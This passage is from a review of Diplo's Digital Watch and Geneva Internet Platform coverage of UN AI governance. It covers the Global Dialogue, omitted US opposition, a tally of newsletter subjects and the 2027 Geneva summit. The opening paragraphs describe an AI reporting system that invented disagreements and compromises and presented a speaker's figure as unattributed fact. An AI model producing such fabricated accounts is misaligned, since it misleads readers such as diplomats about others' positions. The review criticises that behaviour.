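The section on disagreements is the most misleading part. It says Kurbalija and Tara Mansell of the International AIDS Society differed over the role of people and AI in building trust, but the transcript contains no such dispute. Kurbalija spoke about Geneva as a place where knowledge is created, and Mansell later said that AI cannot trust a website as a person does. The system also produced "suggested compromises" for an awards ceremony at which nobody was negotiating. It probably did so because every report has the same headings to fill. The invention is harmless here, but in a report on a real negotiation it could give a diplomat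 the wrong idea of another country's position.

Nathalie Fontanet, a member of Geneva's cantonal government, said in her speech that only 1.84% of links on Geneva-based websites point to one another. The system reported her words accurately, but it repeated the number in section after section and presented it in the takeaways as a fact, without attributing it to her. It also listed the two analysts as agreeing with her about this fragmentation, which could lead a reader to think the figure came from their work. Neither had mentioned it, and the GIP's analysis of the awards doesn't contain it or measure links between sites.

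Diplo has measured such links separately in Digital Watch's undated *Table of interconnections of Geneva’s websites*, which covers 44 sites and gives a total of 0.49%, about a quarter of Fontanet's figure. She may have had a newer count or one that covered different sites. The choice of sites greatly affects the total. The sites of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the University of Geneva and the International Labour Organization account for 73% of all the links in the table, and leaving out these three would triple the total to 1.5%.

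Either figure supports Fontanet's claim that Geneva's organisations seldom link to one another. It is less certain that they work in isolation. In Digital Watch's *Online interlinkages in International Geneva*, Diplo uses links as a stand-in for cooperation but acknowledges that organisations can refer to one another and collaborate in other ways. The GIP's website ranks first in the table, with 64% of its links going to Geneva sites, and Digital Watch ranks second with 26%. Both are Diplo sites, and they probably rank high partly because Diplo's sites link to each other.

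## How do they cover AI governance in Geneva and at the UN?

Digital Watch explains the UN's AI meetings clearly and gives diplomats the practical details they need to attend. It covers the politics less well, and its main pages about the UN's new forum on AI governance omit US opposition to it. The monthly newsletter covers national AI plans and online abuse much more than the safety of the most capable models. Its suggestions for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva include no criticism of the event, which the Swiss government, a funder of the GIP, will host.

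### The processes a diplomat in Geneva has to follow

Much of the UN's current work on AI comes from the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which member states agreed to create a scientific panel and a yearly forum. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* (2026), a digest from DENIC, Germany's .de domain registry. The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase Digital Watch (2026) quoted in its February newsletter.

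The panel presents that report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ITU scheduled its AI for Good summit for 7 to 10 July. At that summit, companies and researchers demonstrate uses of AI in fields such as health care and education. The WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting on digital development, overlapped with both.

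Digital Watch (2026) reported in its January newsletter that the final text of the WSIS+20 review also addresses AI, mainly as a matter of skills. The text calls on a working group of UN agencies to map existing AI training, find the gaps and develop programmes such as a fellowship for government officials. UN members adopted it without a vote.

Geneva will also host an AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is part of a series outside the UN that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three summits, and Abu Dhabi will follow Geneva in 2028.

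### The Global Dialogue, from resolution to first meeting

The General Assembly set the Dialogue's rules in August 2025, and the Assembly's president launched it in New York on 25 September. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* covered the Dialogue's origin in the Compact, its subjects, and its first two host cities, Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

Digital Watch's newsletter for that week, *Weekly #231 UNGA80 turns spotlight on digital issues and AI governance* (2025), covered the launch and the UN's open call for candidates for the scientific panel. It also included a report on the third day of speeches by national leaders, sorted by subject and country. Liechtenstein warned that AI was developing "with lightning speed and largely unchecked", and the European Union asked other countries to match the ambition of its own AI rules. Months before the governments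 met in Geneva, a diplomat could use the report to see which of them wanted binding rules and which had talked mostly about development.

In 2026 Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* covered a press briefing by the Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Tammsaar said the forum would connect existing initiatives instead of duplicating them. Interested groups had asked for human rights to be both a separate theme and part of every other discussion. The article also reported that military uses of AI were outside the Dialogue's mandate and that the second meeting would be in May 2027.

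Digital Watch's event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, listed four themes: human rights, AI's opportunities and implications, the gaps in access to AI between countries, and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The launch article had also listed open-source AI among the Dialogue's subjects, but it does not appear in any of the four titles. The event page included the registration deadline of 25 June and a warning that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity.

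Digital Watch seems to have covered almost the whole programme. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page on the website of a UN-led e-commerce partnership, repeats the observatory's description of the event and lists eleven sessions under the heading "Session reports". A small mission would want these reports because a country with one attaché in the building could follow only half of the thematic debate in person. The discussions of safety and human rights ran at the same time for three hours on the second morning, and the other two themes overlapped the previous afternoon.

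The meeting had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. CADE, a civil society consortium in which Diplo takes part, listed the AI divide, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the recurring themes of the co-chairs' summary.

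The monthly newsletter did much less to prepare its readers for the Dialogue. The three issues covering December 2025 to March 2026 mention it only once, as the place where the scientific panel will present its report. None has an item on the forum itself, although the UN says it consulted governments and others about it for eight months before it opened.

Digital Watch can cover a UN process in much more depth. In March 2026 the UN opened a permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, which López also chairs. Digital Watch (2026) published a long article on the first session in its March newsletter, with enough detail for a new attaché to prepare for the next session from that article alone. It named the countries on each side of the main disputes. For example, Russia, with support from Iran, China and others, wanted all states to approve the leaders of the forum's working groups,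 while the EU, Egypt, Senegal and many more were content to let the chair appoint them.

The GIP also helped organise an online event in February 2026 about a UN working group on data governance. Digital Watch's summary set out three disagreements, including whether countries should let data flow freely across borders or keep the right to restrict it. Its articles on the Dialogue don't give a similar account of who disagreed with whom. This may be partly because the Dialogue had not yet met, and because governments have less to fight over in a discussion forum than in a negotiation, though one important government had already made its position public.

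### American opposition to the Dialogue

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House official Michael Kratios announced a programme to export American AI and said he opposed the UN's planned Dialogue. DENIC reported this in one sentence and added that the summit's final declaration did not mention the UN's work on AI. *News from around the globe*, in the media regulation journal InterMedia, put the American position in its headline about the summit.

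Digital Watch covered the same summit in its February newsletter without mentioning American opposition to the Dialogue. The article described the Indian prime minister's "MANAV Vision" for AI governance point by point and explained participating organisations' voluntary commitments. The item directly above it called the scientific panel "historic" and quoted the UN Secretary-General on its importance. The launch article, the report on the press briefing and the event page do not mention the American opposition either.

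Digital Watch came closest to reporting US opposition to the Dialogue in *Why Geneva’s AI week matters more than a single summit*, an analysis from before the July meeting. It cited CSIS, a Washington think tank, for the view that the Dialogue reflected a wider realignment involving the United States, China and the countries of the Global South. A reader could guess from this that the powers disagreed, but would not learn that the United States, home to the leading AI companies, had spoken out against the forum.

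Digital Watch does report elsewhere that Washington is at odds with the UN. Its January newsletter opened the news section with the American withdrawal from dozens of UN bodies, and in February it described a State Department cable telling diplomats to oppose other countries' data laws. The omission is more likely due to its choice of sources. The articles on the Dialogue draw heavily on UN documents, press briefings and speeches, and officials promoting a new forum have little reason to talk about who rejects it. Digital Watch publishes so many short updates that one of them may well have reported Kratsios's remarks, but a diplomat who relied on the pages about the Dialogue would have gone into the meeting without knowing a basic fact about it.

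Outside accounts gave more weight to the politics. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the Dialogue as one of several meetings held within about six weeks, including a G7 summit where the heads of AI companies joined the leaders. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) reported that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had called for "a symphony of international cooperation" on AI. It also covered a speech in which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the Dialogue had given every nation a seat at the table. China publicly supported cooperation, while the United States rejected the forum.

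The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticised the Dialogue's design but credited it with bringing concerns about human rights and the environment, long confined to activists and academics, into a high-level forum of governments. The paper judged the Dialogue "constrained by the scale of its own ambitions", because talk alone can only do so much about problems with deeper political roots.

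Some outsiders were less critical. *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026), from the consumer and trade NGO CUTS International, called the opening day "an important milestone" and described a growing consensus on the need for cooperation. Digital Watch had described the meeting's mandate correctly, but the speakers did not keep to it. According to UN Geneva's *AI Governance*, Guterres opened the meeting by warning about civilian AI chips moving to the battlefield and about "killer robots".

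### What the monthly newsletter covers

The monthly newsletter has a separate AI governance section of short items, most of which begin with the name of a country or organisation. The three issues for December 2025 to March 2026 contain 55 items. The table sorts them by main subject.

| Main subject | Dec–Jan | Feb | March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National plans, investment and skills | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
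| Child safety, deepfakes and other harm to users | 4 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Laws, regulation and court rulings | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Partnerships and summits outside the UN | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| UN bodies and processes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety of the most capable models | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Military use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All items | 24 | 21 | 10 | 55 |

Some items could go in more than one row. Two of the child safety items report warnings from the UN or its children's fund, UNICEF, and moving them to the UN row would raise its total to five. Companies have no row because most items about them concern government or court actions, such as Italy closing its case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers.

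Even on a generous count, less than a tenth of the items are about the UN. Other parts of the newsletter partly make up for this. The January issue had a full article on WSIS+20, and the regular round-up of events in Geneva often covers AI. Five of the six events in the March round-up were about AI, including an ITU workshop on digital identities for AI agents and an International Labour Organization session on AI and the economy. But the AI section covered Morocco's national AI plan in more detail than the UN forum due to meet in Geneva that summer.

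The longer articles are strongest when many governments react to the same event. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the AI tool built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Digital Watch set out the responses of ten jurisdictions, including investigations in Britain and Canada and temporary blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. A ministry drafting its own rules could compare these responses in a few minutes.

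It also followed the main dispute about military use from one issue to the next. In February it explained that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", while the company wanted firm limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In March Digital Watch reported that a federal judge had temporarily blocked the decision, and summarised the judge's legal reasons.

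### How much attention does frontier-model safety get?

Only three of the 55 items deal mainly with the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. The risks include AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people losing control of the systems. Two of the three items describe the same publication, the second International AI Safety Report. The third is about more than 100 British parliamentarians who wanted binding rules for advanced AI, including mandatory testing.

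Digital Watch's two summaries of the safety report emphasise different points. The January summary said that leading systems outperformed human experts in areas such as mathematics and some software tasks, and that safeguards were still incomplete. The February summary highlighted deepfakes, cyber misuse and emotional reliance on AI companions. Neither mentions biological weapons or loss of control.

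The proportions are defensible because a news digest has to reflect what governments do, and in those months governments announced investment plans and acted against deepfakes far more often than they regulated frontier models. But this coverage doesn't help a diplomat preparing for the Dialogue's discussion of safe and trustworthy AI, who would need to know which dangers the experts took most seriously and how good the evidence was.

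Digital Watch also covers AI outside its monthly AI section. Its *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* is a full report of a session in New Delhi where officials and safety advocates discussed how governments could coordinate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release to the public. Digital Watch (2026) made the model's capabilities and the reasons for restricting it one of the main topics of that month's newsletter. Another item reported that the model had helped find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software.

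The editors can sound tired of warnings about catastrophic risk. In September 2025 a group that included Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Digital Watch reported the demands fairly and explained that the call stood out for its prominent supporters and its deadline. But it introduced the call by remarking that warnings of existential threats were "far from new" and that some public figure seemed to raise concerns every week. How often a warning is repeated is little guide to whether it is true, and the editors did not discuss the evidence.

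### The argument against cyberspace

Many of the newsletter's longer essays on AI come from Kurbalija. The January 2026 forecast featured his views, and the March essay on buying "intelligence on a meter" and the main article in May were both adapted from his blog posts. In the May article, Digital Watch (2026) praised Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. According to the article, the pope sees existential risk less in a takeover by superintelligence than in the people who own and operate AI, which is close to Kurbalija's position.

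The February essay, on why cyberspace does not exist, is unsigned, but Digital Watch's *How early internet choices shaped today’s AI* attributes the same argument to a post on Kurbalija's blog. It begins with two events of 8 February 1996. The American writer John Perry Barlow published a declaration in Davos that governments had "no sovereignty" in cyberspace, and President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 of that law prevents courts from treating an internet platform as the publisher of what its users post.

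The essay argues that the internet is not a separate world, because every email and every question to an AI system passes through cables and servers on some country's territory. It says the idea of a separate world made exceptional rules seem reasonable and helped a protection meant for small start-ups survive while they grew into some of the world's most valuable companies. The essay cites the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued that the internet needed no special law, just as horses had needed none. It concludes that anyone who designs and profits from an AI system should answer for its foreseeable effects.

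The history is useful for a newcomer, but the conclusion needs more support than the essay gives it. Someone can defend Section 230 without believing in a separate cyberspace. A government could accept that servers are physical and still protect platforms from lawsuits so that they don't delete lawful speech to be safe. The essay also says that AI companies "often rely" on such protections, but it names no case in which a company did so successfully. A chatbot's answer is harder to fit under a rule about users' posts because the company's own system writes it.

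If existing law is enough for new technologies, as Easterbrook argues, that counts against special laws for AI as well as special immunities, though the essay doesn't mention the implication for special laws. Supporters of the EU's AI Act would probably agree that companies should be responsible for their systems, but they think general law is too slow or too vague to ensure it. American courts may settle part of the question. The next month's newsletter reported that juries had found Meta and YouTube liable for harming young users, on claims about how the companies designed and presented their platforms. Both planned to appeal.

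### The road to Geneva 2027

The Geneva Internet Platform's home page invites readers to follow the road to the 2027 summit, which it calls "a global journey shaping AI's future". Digital Watch was more specific in its February newsletter, where it proposed ten "signposts" for the summit: innovation, governance, subsidiarity, "EspriTech", trust, apprenticeship, humanity, institutions, multilateralism and sovereignty.

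Under multilateralism, Digital Watch suggests using AI to trace whether contributions to a public consultation ended up in the final document, so that a small NGO could check whether its own was used. Subsidiarity is the Swiss principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. Digital Watch would apply it by developing AI in local communities instead of leaving it to a few large platforms.

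Much of the rest praises the host. Digital Watch describes Switzerland as a leading innovator with "high trust capital", a cautious approach to regulation and centuries of experience of a human-centred society, but doesn't discuss the country's shortcomings. Diplo also has an interest in the event. The apprenticeship signpost recommends a way of learning about AI that Diplo already teaches, and the introduction offers Diplo's research and training to support the summit.

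Digital Watch's ten signposts include no criticism of the summit and leave out some obvious questions. The United States refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit, as DENIC notes, but Digital Watch does not discuss how Geneva could get a different result. It hopes the summit will clarify the purpose of international organisations, but the previous host's declaration left out the UN's AI work altogether. Participating organisations promised in New Delhi to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in neglected languages, but the signposts include no proposal to check by June 2027 whether they have done so.

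The signpost on trust also contains a questionable claim about risk. Digital Watch writes there that concern has moved from the survival of humanity, the focus in 2023, to existing problems such as disinformation and jobs, and increasingly to the control of AI by a few companies. That may describe the debate among diplomats, but two months later Digital Watch was writing in its newsletter about a model that its developer had kept from the public. Summit delegates who treated dangerous capabilities as a concern of 2023 would be poorly prepared for such models.

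Kurbalija's own complaints about the big AI summits would have been a good starting point for the article, but Digital Watch said only that it hoped the Geneva summit would be "more than just an event".
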